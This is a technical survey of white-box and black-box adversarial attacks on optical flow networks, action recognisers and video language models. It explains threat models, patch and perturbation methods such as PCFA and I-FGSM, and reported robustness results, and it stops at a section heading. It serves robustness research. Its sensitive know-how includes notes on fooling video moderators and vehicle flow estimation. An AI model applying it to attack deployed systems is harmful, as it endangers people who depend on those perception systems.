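# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on video and motion perception

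## What the attacker can see and change

An adversarial attack on a video perception system is a deliberate change to the system's input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes its neural network give a wrong answer. The attacker may edit a video file, tamper with the signal between a camera and a computer, or put an object in front of the lens. Researchers worked out such attacks for image classifiers in 2013 and have since extended them to networks that estimate motion, recognise actions, track objects and answer questions about video. Published attacks range from those that need little more than a printer to those that need a full copy of the network and the exact frames it is about to process.

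### What video models compute

Optical flow is the apparent movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. A flow estimator takes two frames and returns a vector $(u, v)$ for every pixel, its displacement across and down the image. The classical approach, as Ranjan, Janai and colleagues explain in *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), rests on brightness constancy: a point keeps its brightness as it moves, so the algorithm looks for the field that makes

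$$I(x, y, t) \approx I(x+u,\; y+v,\; t+1)$$

hold as nearly as possible at every pixel. Many pixels share the same brightness, so the algorithm also needs a smoothness rule that ties neighbouring vectors together. Since FlowNet appeared in 2015, neural networks have largely replaced this search. They learn from examples to go straight from two frames to a flow field.

Those examples are mostly computer-generated, because true motion is hard to measure in real video. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* that annotating a few tens of points over a few seconds of video can take several hours. The driving benchmark KITTI, on which many attack papers rely, gets its reference flow from a laser scanner and from 3D car models fitted to the moving vehicles. Its 2015 training set has only 200 annotated examples.

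Apparent motion can differ from real motion. When a lamp brightens in a still room, the pixels change but nothing moves. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines flow as the true 3D motion of visible surfaces, projected onto the image, and Reijalt and colleagues include 250 static scenes with changing light, where the correct flow is zero everywhere. An attacker exploits a similar mismatch by changing a scene's appearance but not its motion.

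An action recogniser assigns a label such as "archery" to a clip. *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a design in which one network classifies single frames and a second classifies motion. The motion network receives a stack of typically ten flow fields, each with a horizontal and a vertical channel, so its input has 20 channels and contains no video frames. The system then combines the two networks' class scores by averaging them or with a small trained classifier. Simonyan and Zisserman computed the flow in advance with a classical algorithm, because computing it during training, at 0.06 seconds per frame pair, would have slowed training. Other recognisers skip flow and apply 3D convolutions, filters that span time as well as space, to a stack of frames.

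On UCF-101, a standard set of 13,320 clips, the frame network alone reached 73.0% accuracy and the motion network alone reached 83.7%. From these figures, Inkawhich et al. (2018) conclude in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* that fooling the motion network compromises the whole model. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the frame network's scores also contribute to the final answer.

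A tracker receives the position of an object or point in one frame and returns its position in later ones. Point tracking is similar enough to flow that Reijalt and colleagues turned a tracking benchmark of 30 videos into a flow test by keeping only the points visible in both of two nearby frames. But many trackers search around the last known position, so one bad frame can cause errors in the frames after it.

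Video language models take a clip and a question and reply in text. A vision encoder turns frames into vectors, and a connector passes these to a language model, which writes the answer. Many of these models have no explicit motion step. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that encodes each sampled frame as an independent image and puts a written timestamp before it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes similar text timestamps. The sampling is sparse. MOSS-VL usually takes one or two frames per second, though the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) allows up to 16. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5 at one frame per second and InternVL3.5 on 32 frames regardless of video length. At one frame per second, the model never receives 24 of every 25 frames in a 25-frame-per-second video, so perturbing only those frames has no effect.

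### The perturbation and its limits

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on one because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could refute the claim by replacing the picture.

For optical flow, Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, gave a general form that covers the earlier attacks too. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the two frames, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that the attacker adds to them. The network $F$ then outputs the attacked flow $\tilde f = F(I_1+\delta_1,\, I_2+\delta_2)$. The attacker solves

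$$\min_{\delta_1,\,\delta_2} \; L(\tilde f, f^{\,\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|(\delta_1,\delta_2)\| \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le I_k + \delta_k \le 1 \;\; (k=1,2).$$

$L$ measures the distance between the attacked flow and the flow the attacker wants. The first constraint caps the size of the change at $\varepsilon$, and the second keeps every pixel a valid colour. Common targets are zero flow, which would erase all motion, and the reverse of the unattacked flow. An attacker with no target instead maximises the distance from the correct or unattacked flow.

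The formula fixes the size of the change and measures how close the attacker can get to the target. Attacks on classifiers often minimise the change needed to flip the label instead. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that a flow field has no label to flip, and that nobody knows in advance whether a network can output a given target. Attacks on action recognisers and language models aim for a wrong label or a wrong statement, so studies report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker meets the stated goal.

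To solve the problem efficiently the attacker uses the gradient, a list with one number per pixel value that gives the rate at which $L$ changes when that value rises slightly. Anyone who holds the network's weights can compute the whole list in one backward pass. The simplest use of it is a single signed-gradient step, which Inkawhich and colleagues apply to every frame of a clip:

$$I' = I + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L).$$

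Adding a gradient step to the pixel values raises the loss, which suits an attacker who wants any error. An attacker who wants a specific output subtracts the step instead. Clipping then brings invalid pixel values back into range. Stronger attacks repeat many small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.50, 0.20, 0.99 and 0.70, and the gradient is +0.8, −0.1, +0.3 and 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the step produces 0.52, 0.18, 1.01 and 0.70, and clipping reduces the third value to 1.00. The actual changes are +0.02, −0.02, +0.01 and 0. Multiplying each change by its gradient entry and adding the results gives a predicted rise in the loss of 0.021. The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the second pixel moves as far as the first but adds only an eighth as much to the predicted rise.

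Three norms measure this same change differently:

- L0 counts the altered pixels: 3.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squares: $\sqrt{0.0004+0.0004+0.0001} = 0.03$.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.02.

If the attacker had instead changed the second pixel from 0.20 to 0.90, L0 would fall to 1, while L2 and L-infinity would rise to 0.7. An adversarial patch similarly makes large changes to a small area. Faint noise over the whole frame has a tiny L-infinity norm and an L0 norm near the total number of pixels. Schmalfuss and colleagues divide L2 by the square root of the number of values, so that a given bound means the same thing at every resolution. The signed step above then measures 0.015, or about 1.5% of the brightness range per value.

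An attacker optimises a frame-specific perturbation for one pair of frames or one clip. For a universal perturbation, the attacker minimises the average loss over many pairs, hoping it also works on new ones. Ranjan and colleagues trained their patches this way, with random positions, rotations of up to 10 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, because an attacker cannot control exactly how a printed pattern will appear to a camera.

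### Error against the truth, or change in the prediction

The usual distance between two flow fields $f$ and $g$ over $N$ pixels is the average endpoint error, or EPE:

$$\text{EPE}(f, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \|f_j - g_j\|_2 .$$

It is an average length in pixels, and it means little until one knows which two fields went in. Consider a flow field of just two pixels:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
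|---|---|---|
| True flow | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unattacked prediction | (7, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Attacked prediction | (13, 4) | (0, 2) |

The attack raises the EPE against the true flow from (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 pixels to (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 pixels. The EPE between the attacked and unattacked predictions is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 pixels. At pixel A, the prediction moves six pixels, but its error stays at five. If the attacker's target is zero flow, the attack moves the predictions further from it, increasing the average distance from 4.0 to 7.8 pixels.

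Studies compare the attacked prediction with the true flow, the unattacked prediction, or both. Ranjan and colleagues optimised their patches against the network's own predictions, which let them train on about 32,000 unlabelled frames, then reported error against the annotated true flow. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, also report error against the true flow, which they set to zero under a pasted patch. Schmalfuss and colleagues report the deviation from the unattacked prediction. The attack in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) maximises error against the true flow, or against the unattacked prediction where no true flow is available.

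Oei and colleagues argue for comparing predictions because error against the true flow mixes accuracy with stability. A network that returns the same field for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Schmalfuss and colleagues add that altered frames may have a different, unknown true flow. However, a robot that steers by flow needs accurate flow, and a large deviation could in principle be a correction. Oei and colleagues accept that other uses may call for a measure based on the truth. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) keeps the deviation and the change in error separate, which seems better. For the two-pixel example, this would give a deviation of 4.0 and a change in error of +1.0.

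### Kinds of access behind the labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides the closest thing to official definitions in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2025). It describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture, hyperparameters and any defences. Black-box attackers have little or no knowledge of the system, though they may be able to query the model. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between, such as those who know the architecture but not the parameters.

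In video research, a white-box attacker usually has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has at most the model's outputs. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, which for video language models is often a public encoder. *WIRE* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-Video and Molmo2 as models with encoders of the SigLIP family or style, and MOSS-VL's encoder was initialized from Qwen3-VL's. Further training changes the weights, so the public copy is only a good guess at the encoder in use.

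"Black-box" is used more loosely than "white-box". Ranjan and colleagues use it for a patch that they optimised on two flow networks together and then tested on seven methods, including those two. Schmalfuss and colleagues, like Inkawhich and colleagues, use it for transfer, where perturbations trained on one network are applied to others. Schrodi and colleagues describe as "zero query black-box" a striped patch that they designed by hand, without optimising it against the target. In *FrameShield* (2025), however, a black-box attacker estimates gradients by querying the target repeatedly, and *TenAd* (2025) treats the number of queries as a crucial criterion for such attacks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) puts a version that never contacts the target and a version that probes it under the same heading. A black-box success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a list of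 what the attacker could use.

An attacker's access can be described by five things, the first of which is the model's weights, from which the attacker can compute gradients. The second is the target's output. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the attacker receives confidence values, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker receives only the final label. With scores, the attacker can make a rough estimate of the gradient by changing the input slightly, querying the model again and noting the difference. Doing this one value at a time is impractical for video, since 16 colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 2.4 million values, so the attacker has to choose more carefully which changes to test. Many flow systems return no output to outsiders. For example, a car may use flow internally, but a bystander sees only whether it brakes.

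Third, an attacker may or may not know the preprocessing and defences. Before the network runs, software selects frames, resizes them and rescales their values, and it may also filter out suspicious regions. Small differences in these steps can affect accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues found that earlier experiments had scaled the inputs of FlowNetC, a FlowNet variant, differently from its training, and correcting this alone cut its unattacked error on KITTI from 14.52 to 11.50 pixels. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should always assume the attacker knows the defence, following the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure even when its design is public. With a commercial service, an outsider may not know even the ordinary preprocessing steps. *MEDit-Bench*, for example, uploaded whole videos to Gemini and left frame sampling and resolution to the service.

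Researchers in a laboratory always have the fourth kind of access, the target's video frames at run time, so it is easy to overlook. A frame-specific perturbation depends on both frames of a pair. On a live feed, the attacker would have to hold back the first frame until the second arrived, compute the change and pass both on, with only 40 milliseconds between frames at 25 frames per second. The second frame is also the first frame of the next pair, so one altered version has to serve both. Experiments on separate frame pairs impose neither constraint. Schrodi and colleagues hold that well-designed flow networks are robust in practice as long as attackers cannot reach the image stream. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, think that a network that fails under small bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats as well. For motion networks, the disagreement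 depends on how effective an attack remains when the attacker has to prepare it without the frames.

The last distinction is the channel through which the attacker changes the model's input. Much of the literature assumes, often without saying so, that the attacker edits pixel values directly. An attacker who can only alter the scene has to account for printing, lighting, viewing angle, motion blur and the camera itself. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. The channel does not depend on whether the attacker has access to the model's weights. In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026), the attacker shines infrared light into the scene and chooses the pattern with a genetic algorithm, which needs the target's responses but no gradients.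 NIST's taxonomy, by contrast, discusses physical attacks such as stickers on road signs in its section on white-box evasion.

### Four attackers

Four imagined attackers show how these kinds of access come apart.

| | Weights | Outputs returned | Preprocessing and defences | Victim's frames at run time | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider at the developer | Yes | All, including scores and flow fields | Known | Only with access to the live feed | Pixels if the insider can plant software, otherwise the scene |
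| Buyer of the product | Only by extracting them from the device | The product's behaviour, as often as the buyer likes | Partly discoverable by testing | On the buyer's own unit only | Pixels on that unit, the scene for anyone else's |
| User of a paid interface | No, but perhaps an open encoder | Text or labels, sometimes scores | Mostly hidden | The user's own uploads only | Pixels of those uploads |
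| Passer-by with a printed sign | No | None, or visible behaviour | Unknown | None | The scene |

Most white-box experiments resemble an attack by an insider who can also access the live video. An insider without the feed knows every weight but can only use a universal perturbation or a patch. The buyer is classed as a black-box attacker but has an advantage if the manufacturer ships the same network in every unit. The victim's unit then has the same weights as the one the buyer tested, and only the scene remains uncertain.

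A user of a paid interface cannot see the model's weights but can change every pixel of the input and take days to do it. Google, for example, lets paying Gemini users upload video files of up to 20 gigabytes and ask the model about them. The attack works only on videos that the user uploads or persuades someone else to upload. This is enough to get a clip past an automated moderator, but not to attack the vision system in a stranger's car.

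The passer-by has the least access on every axis, but the pattern on the sign may have been designed by someone with more. An accomplice could buy the product or download a similar open model, take as long as needed to compute a pattern, and hand over the print. A threat model for a physical attack therefore has to cover what was available to both the person who designed the pattern and the person who puts it in front of the camera.

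## Full-access experiments on optical flow networks

A researcher who has a flow network's weights and the frames it will process can search directly for the most damaging change within a set limit. Three groups did this between 2019 and 2022, on networks published between 2015 and 2021. Anyone can confirm the damage a search finds by feeding the altered frames to the same network. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the network is robust, because a better search might succeed. Neither result shows how likely an attack is, which depends on who has this access and what they want to do with it.

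### A patch trained on random frames and positions

Ranjan and colleagues published the first attack on optical flow networks. They wanted a small pattern that would work wherever it landed, so they trained a patch to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f \cdot \tilde f}{\|f\|\,\|\tilde f\|}\right].$$

Here $f$ is the network's flow for an unaltered frame pair, $\tilde f$ is its flow with the patch in both frames, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random frame pairs and patch positions, rotations and sizes. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two flow vectors at a pixel. It equals 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the ideal patch reverses the flow.

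In each round of training, the program samples a frame pair and records the flow the network predicts. It then rotates and scales the patch slightly and pastes it at the same random position in both frames, so the patch doesn't move relative to the camera, like a sticker on a windscreen. The program runs the network again and uses a backward pass to compute the gradient of the cosine between the two flows with respect to the patch's pixels. It then adjusts those pixels to lower the cosine.

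The cosine does not depend on vector length. If the original vector is (10, 0), the attacked vectors (−1, 0) and (−100, 0) both score −1, although they lie 11 and 110 pixels away from it. An attacker using this objective therefore cannot control how large the errors become.

Ranjan and colleagues trained separate patches in four sizes for each of five networks. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 are encoder-decoders, which compress the frames into a coarse internal representation and expand it into a flow field. SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future first estimate the motion at low resolution, then refine it at higher resolutions. The table gives each network's EPE in pixels against the true flow on KITTI 2015, with the patch at a random position.

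| Network | No patch | 0.1% of image | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

A 25-by-25-pixel patch doubled FlowNetC's error. In one example, a patch covering about half a percent of the image disturbed FlowNetC's flow estimates across roughly half the image. On PWC-Net and Back2Future, the damage stayed within the patch.

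Part of the effect on the encoder-decoders came from an input-scaling mistake that Schrodi and colleagues found. The 2019 experiments scaled the inputs of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 to run from −1 to 1, whereas the networks' developers had trained them on pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, with the average colour then subtracted. The wrong scaling doubled the contrast of every input. This may have strengthened the patches, since Schrodi and colleagues also found that the damage from a striped patch rose steeply with the contrast between its stripes.

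They repeated the attack with both scalings. Their figures under attack are for the worst position on a coarse grid in each image, so they are not directly comparable with the random-position figures above.

| Network and input scaling | No patch | 2.1% patch | 4.8% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, as in 2019 | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, corrected | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, as in 2019 | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
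| FlowNet2, corrected | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

With the correct scaling, the smaller of these patches raises FlowNet2's error by 23% instead of 133%. FlowNetC's error still more than quadruples, so the original finding holds for that network. Schrodi and colleagues trace the weakness to how FlowNetC matches repetitive patterns, a problem that most later designs avoid.

The patch's position also affects the more robust networks. PWC-Net's error rose by 0.8 pixels with the patch at a random position and by 5.5 pixels in the worst-position test. The error of RAFT, a 2020 network that refines its flow estimate in repeated updates, rose from 5.86 to 8.48 pixels at the worst position. But an attacker must know the image to find the worst position, and a real patch cannot jump to a new place in every frame.

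### Steering the flow to a chosen target

With access to every pixel of both frames, an attacker can go beyond causing errors and choose the output. Schrodi and colleagues showed this with an iterative version of the signed-gradient step, known as I-FGSM. With $L$ as the squared distance between the network's flow and a target field, each step updates the perturbation in both frames:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - 0.002 \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\tilde f, f^{\text{target}})\big).$$

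No pixel value may change by more than 0.02 from its original, or about 5 on the 0–255 brightness scale of an ordinary image. Ten attack steps in the same direction bring a pixel to this limit. Further steps can still help because some pixel values have to be adjusted in the opposite direction as the flow changes.

The targets included the flow field of a different street scene and a field that depicts the number 42, for which the program ran 100 steps. In both cases the network's output came to resemble the target. Schrodi and colleagues then measured the effect on PWC-Net, RAFT and their own more robust variant of FlowNetC, using ten KITTI frame pairs and bounds from 0.002 to 0.02. The output moved closer to the target at every bound, and larger bounds allowed a closer match. They conclude that an attacker can produce virtually any flow. Ten pairs at reduced resolution are limited evidence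 for such a broad claim, though later attacks also suggest it.

*Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, 2022) describes an attack that corrupts the flow of one class of object, such as vehicles or people. An extra term in the loss penalises changes elsewhere, so the rest of the field stays nearly the same and the attack is less conspicuous than one that makes the field depict a number. This kind of error could matter more for a car than widespread noise would, because methods that estimate time to collision often use flow, and a monitoring system has little to detect in a field that looks normal.

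### The Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack

Schmalfuss and colleagues thought the earlier attacks were too weak to measure robustness. The patch had to work at any position, and I-FGSM was designed for speed. Its usual form stops once it reaches the bound, so it never searches along the bound for better perturbations. They designed their Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) to do as much damage as possible under a fixed limit on the L2 norm, regardless of whether anyone could carry it out in the real world.

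Most fast optimisers cannot handle a hard limit directly, so PCFA turns the limit into a cost. It minimises

$$L(\tilde f, f^{\text{target}}) + \mu \cdot \max\!\big(0,\; \|\delta\|_2^2 - \hat\varepsilon^{\,2}\big),$$

where $\delta$ covers both frames and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the limit on its total L2 norm. Inside the limit, the second term is zero and only the distance to the target counts. Outside it, the penalty grows with the excess. Because $\mu$ is very large (500,000 in the main experiments), going far over the limit costs more than it could gain. PCFA solves this with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves, and takes 20 steps per frame pair. Unlike a signed step, an L-BFGS step can change influential pixels a lot and leave others almost alone.

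The altered pixels also have to remain valid colours. Earlier flow attacks clipped them, but a clipped value no longer responds to small changes in the perturbation, which can leave the optimiser without a useful gradient at that pixel. PCFA instead borrows a change of variables from an attack on image classifiers. For each pixel value it optimises an unrestricted number $w$ and sets

$$I + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\tanh(w) + 1).$$

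Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the resulting pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a pixel value of 0.99 corresponds to a $w$ of about 2.3, and raising $w$ to 3 only increases the pixel value to 0.9975. The method works only when each frame has its own perturbation. A shared perturbation would have to fit two different sets of starting values, so PCFA uses clipping instead.

Schmalfuss and colleagues then compared the EPE, the mean squared error and the cosine from the earlier attacks as measures of distance to the target. They tested these on RAFT, with KITTI frames and an average change of 0.5% of the brightness range. With zero flow as the target and the change of variables, the EPE loss reduced the average distance to the target to 3.54 pixels, and the squared error reduced it to 7.46. The cosine left the flow at its starting distance of 32.37 pixels because a zero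 vector has no direction. With clipping instead, the EPE loss reached 3.76 pixels.

The cosine loss did badly even at reversing the flow, the task for which Ranjan and colleagues had used it. The unattacked vectors are 32.37 pixels long on average, so the unattacked flow is about 65 pixels from the reversed target. The EPE loss reduced this distance to 18.84 pixels, while the cosine loss increased it to 86.00 with the change of variables and to 129.44 with clipping. These results are consistent with the fact that the cosine loss ignores vector length, though Schmalfuss and colleagues say only that the optimisation failed to converge.

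PCFA came closer than I-FGSM to zero flow on all five networks tested, at every perturbation size. The test favoured PCFA somewhat, because it had 20 steps to I-FGSM's ten and the comparison used the norm that PCFA controls. With larger perturbations, I-FGSM moved the flow about as far from the original as PCFA did, but ended further from the target. So I-FGSM is the weaker attack for producing a particular output, though perhaps not for producing just any error. With an average change of 5% of the brightness range, PCFA erased the predicted motion almost completely.

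Schmalfuss and colleagues relate such results to a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. Computing it exactly is intractable for neural networks, but every attack gives a lower bound on it. The worst case for RAFT is therefore at least as bad as what PCFA found. A pair of KITTI frames has about 2.8 million pixel values, and PCFA uses gradients to find one combination of changes among all those allowed. Camera noise of the same average size would be very unlikely to produce that combination.

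### Weights without the frames

In the tests above, PCFA computed a new perturbation for each frame pair. Schmalfuss and colleagues also computed universal perturbations. In the next table, the first two columns of figures show how far the attacked flow remained from zero on KITTI, with an average change of 0.5%, separate patterns for the two frames, and clipping. The last two show how far a universal perturbation moved the same network's flow on frames from KITTI and the animated film Sintel that were not used to train the perturbation. All figures are EPEs in pixels.

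| Network | Distance from zero, frame-specific | Distance from zero, universal | Shift on new KITTI frames | Shift on new Sintel frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.22 | 22.03 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| SpyNet | 4.54 | 14.57 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| PWC-Net | 4.28 | 19.13 | 2.99 | 3.38 |
| RAFT | 3.76 | 28.88 | 3.52 | 8.44 |
| GMA | 3.59 | 28.49 | 3.81 | 7.22 |

GMA is a 2021 extension of RAFT. The frame-specific attack reduces RAFT's starting distance to the target, 32.37 pixels, by 88%, while the universal attack reduces it by 11%. Both attacks use the same weights, bound and target, so the difference comes entirely from whether the attacker can tailor the change to the frames.

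Schmalfuss and colleagues trained the universal perturbations in the second column on the same frames they tested them on, an advantage a real attacker would lack, but the perturbations still fell far short. The main limit is therefore that one pattern has to work on every scene, and unfamiliar frames add little to the difficulty. An attacker who had recorded a camera's entire feed in advance would gain little from the recording if they could insert only one fixed pattern.

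Schrodi and colleagues had also tried universal perturbations, using the training procedure from the 2019 patch with five signed-gradient steps. The error against the true flow on KITTI hardly rose at a bound of 0.02 and increased sharply only at much larger bounds, where the pattern would be easy to see. From this result, they conclude that flow networks are robust as long as the image stream stays private.

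That claim holds for control of the output, since no universal perturbation in either study came close to making a network produce a chosen flow. It is too strong as a claim about safety in general.

The 3.5-pixel shift on new frames is small compared with RAFT's average flow on KITTI, but it is not negligible, because RAFT's ordinary error on the KITTI training images is only about 5.9 pixels. The shift on Sintel is larger, at 8.4 pixels, and Schrodi and colleagues tested only on KITTI. The two groups also used different measures, and a prediction can shift considerably while its error against the ground truth rises only modestly.

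Averages also understate how badly attacks affect some images. Schrodi and colleagues report that their universal perturbations did more damage in images with dark, uniform areas, such as shadows, or with fast camera motion. They note that an attacker could exploit such areas by overwriting the true motion with an ambiguous pattern. An attacker who can choose when to act could wait for these conditions.

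Their conclusion also applies only to well-designed networks. The patch against FlowNetC needed no access to the stream, and it multiplied the error several times. On the five networks that PCFA targeted, patches were much weaker. A patch 102 pixels across moved RAFT's flow by 0.76 pixels on new KITTI frames, compared with 3.52 for a universal perturbation over the whole frame. Schmalfuss and colleagues estimate that the patch changed the image at least about as much on average as the universal perturbation did, and perhaps eight times more. They did not include FlowNetC in this comparison.

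The attacker in these universal-noise experiments cannot compute a new perturbation for each frame but can alter the video stream, which is necessary because a perturbation over the whole frame has to reach every pixel. An attacker who can do neither can only change the scene, which these experiments do not test.

### Accuracy and robustness

Schmalfuss and colleagues also ranked the five networks by accuracy and by robustness, measured by how far a frame-specific zero-flow attack moved their predictions. The two rankings were nearly the reverse of each other. RAFT and GMA were the most accurate and moved furthest, SpyNet was the least accurate and moved least, and FlowNet2 and PWC-Net fell in between. They see this as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which other researchers had proposed for image classifiers.

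The choice of target probably exaggerates the pattern. An attack that fully achieves zero flow moves each vector by its own length, so a network that predicts short vectors cannot get a bad robustness score. The results for universal perturbations suggest that SpyNet is such a network. Its flow was about 14 pixels from zero under attack, and a similar perturbation shifted it by only about two, so its unattacked vectors on KITTI probably average no more than 17 pixels, compared with 32 for RAFT. Some of SpyNet's apparent robustness may therefore be a failure to predict large motions. SpyNet's flow also changed least under universal perturbations on both datasets, but these also aimed at zero flow.

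Adversarial training gives more direct evidence of a trade-off, because it changes the robustness of a given network. Schrodi and colleagues generated new attacks during training and fine-tuned three networks on a mixture of attacked and unattacked frames. All three became more robust, even to a stronger attack not used in training. But RAFT's error on unattacked frames rose from 5.47 pixels to 5.96 after training at the smallest bound, 0.002, and to 10.15 at the largest, 0.02. Schrodi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small for RAFT and PWC-Net, which is fair at the smallest bound, but RAFT's error nearly doubled at the largest. Training at the smallest bound added little to RAFT's error but gave no significant protection against attacks at the largest.

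Published accuracy scores are also a poor guide to how a network performs on unfamiliar scenes, even without an attacker. Bauer (2025) points out in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* that developers of new methods commonly report results for each dataset after fine-tuning, which adapts the network to that dataset's characteristics.

### Newer networks and stronger attacks

*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. It evaluated 57 checkpoints, or saved sets of network weights, on three datasets, using nine adversarial attacks and 23 ordinary corruptions, such as noise and bad weather. The methods with the best accuracy on standard benchmarks were consistently unreliable and generalised poorly. This extends the 2022 finding well beyond five networks and makes it hard to argue that the weakness was limited to one generation of designs.

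Such benchmarks include both attacks and corruptions, and *DispBench* (2025), which covers depth estimation from stereo cameras, likewise treats both as causes of unusual input. A developer judging the danger can estimate how often a car will meet snow and weight the result accordingly, but there is no such frequency for a perturbation that someone has to compute from the weights and the live frames. Schrodi and colleagues consider ordinary corruptions the likelier problem, and found that snow, frost and several kinds of noise could badly degrade flow estimates.

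The attacks have also improved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats signed-gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the bound after each one. In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) observed that PGD sums the loss over all pixels, so it may keep working on some pixels while others stay intact. Their attack weights each pixel's loss separately. For a chosen target, the weight is one minus the cosine similarity between the current prediction and the target, so pixels that already match the target count for less. On RAFT, with the same bound and number of steps, the attack brought the predicted flow closer to zero than PGD did and left fewer areas intact.

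CosPGD's weighting is not ideal for optical flow. Before comparing two vectors, CosPGD passes each through a softmax function, which turns its components into positive numbers that add up to one. The result depends only on the difference between the horizontal and vertical components. A flow vector of (3, 3) therefore has the same softmax output as the target (0, 0) and gets a weight of zero, although it is more than four pixels away. A better measure of alignment might produce a stronger attack.

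Some recent work still attacks an older network. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* attacks RAFT with ten steps of PGD, perturbing only the first frame, with a bound of about 0.04. Its defence recovers at most 29.2% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The paper also notes that no standard benchmark exists for optical flow defences.

New designs are not always tested against strong attacks. *SICAF* (2026) presents a flow network for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. Its white-box test uses the single-step signed-gradient attack, which can greatly understate the error that a stronger attack would cause. In the stochastic resonance study, a stereo-matching network had an average error of 14.8 pixels under the single-step attack and 161.7 pixels under the iterative attack, both at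 a bound of 0.02.

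## Attacks through a motion step that has no usable gradient

PCFA and the other full-access attacks on flow networks backpropagate from the flow field to the pixels. This is not possible with many action recognisers, because they compute flow with a classical algorithm before a neural network classifies it. Two common choices are TV-L1, which balances brightness constancy against smoothness, and Farneback, which fits a quadratic polynomial around each pixel and estimates how the polynomials have moved. The usual implementations return a flow field but no gradient, so an attacker who knows every weight of the classifier still cannot use gradients to work out which pixels to change.

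### The missing factor

Take a stack of $N$ frames, $i_0$ to $i_{N-1}$. The flow algorithm $F$ turns each neighbouring pair into a field $X_n = F(i_n, i_{n+1})$, and the classifier receives all $N-1$ fields. If $C$ is the classifier's loss, the chain rule that Inkawhich and colleagues use gives, for any frame between the first and the last,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial i_n} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial X_{n-1}}\,\underbrace{\frac{\partial X_{n-1}}{\partial i_n}}_{\text{missing}} \;+\; \frac{\partial C}{\partial X_n}\,\underbrace{\frac{\partial X_n}{\partial i_n}}_{\text{missing}} .$$

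A middle frame's gradient has two terms, one from each of two flow fields, because the frame ends one pair and begins the next. The first and last frames each belong to one pair and have one term. A middle frame's two terms can conflict. If brightening a pixel raises the loss by 0.3 per unit through the earlier field and lowers it by 0.2 through the later one, the net gradient is only 0.1.

A backward pass through the classifier gives the factors $\partial C/\partial X$, which show how each flow vector should change to raise the loss. The factors $\partial X/\partial i$ show how each flow vector responds to each pixel. Without the second set, the attacker knows what flow would fool the classifier but not how to alter the video to produce it.

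### FlowNet2 in place of TV-L1

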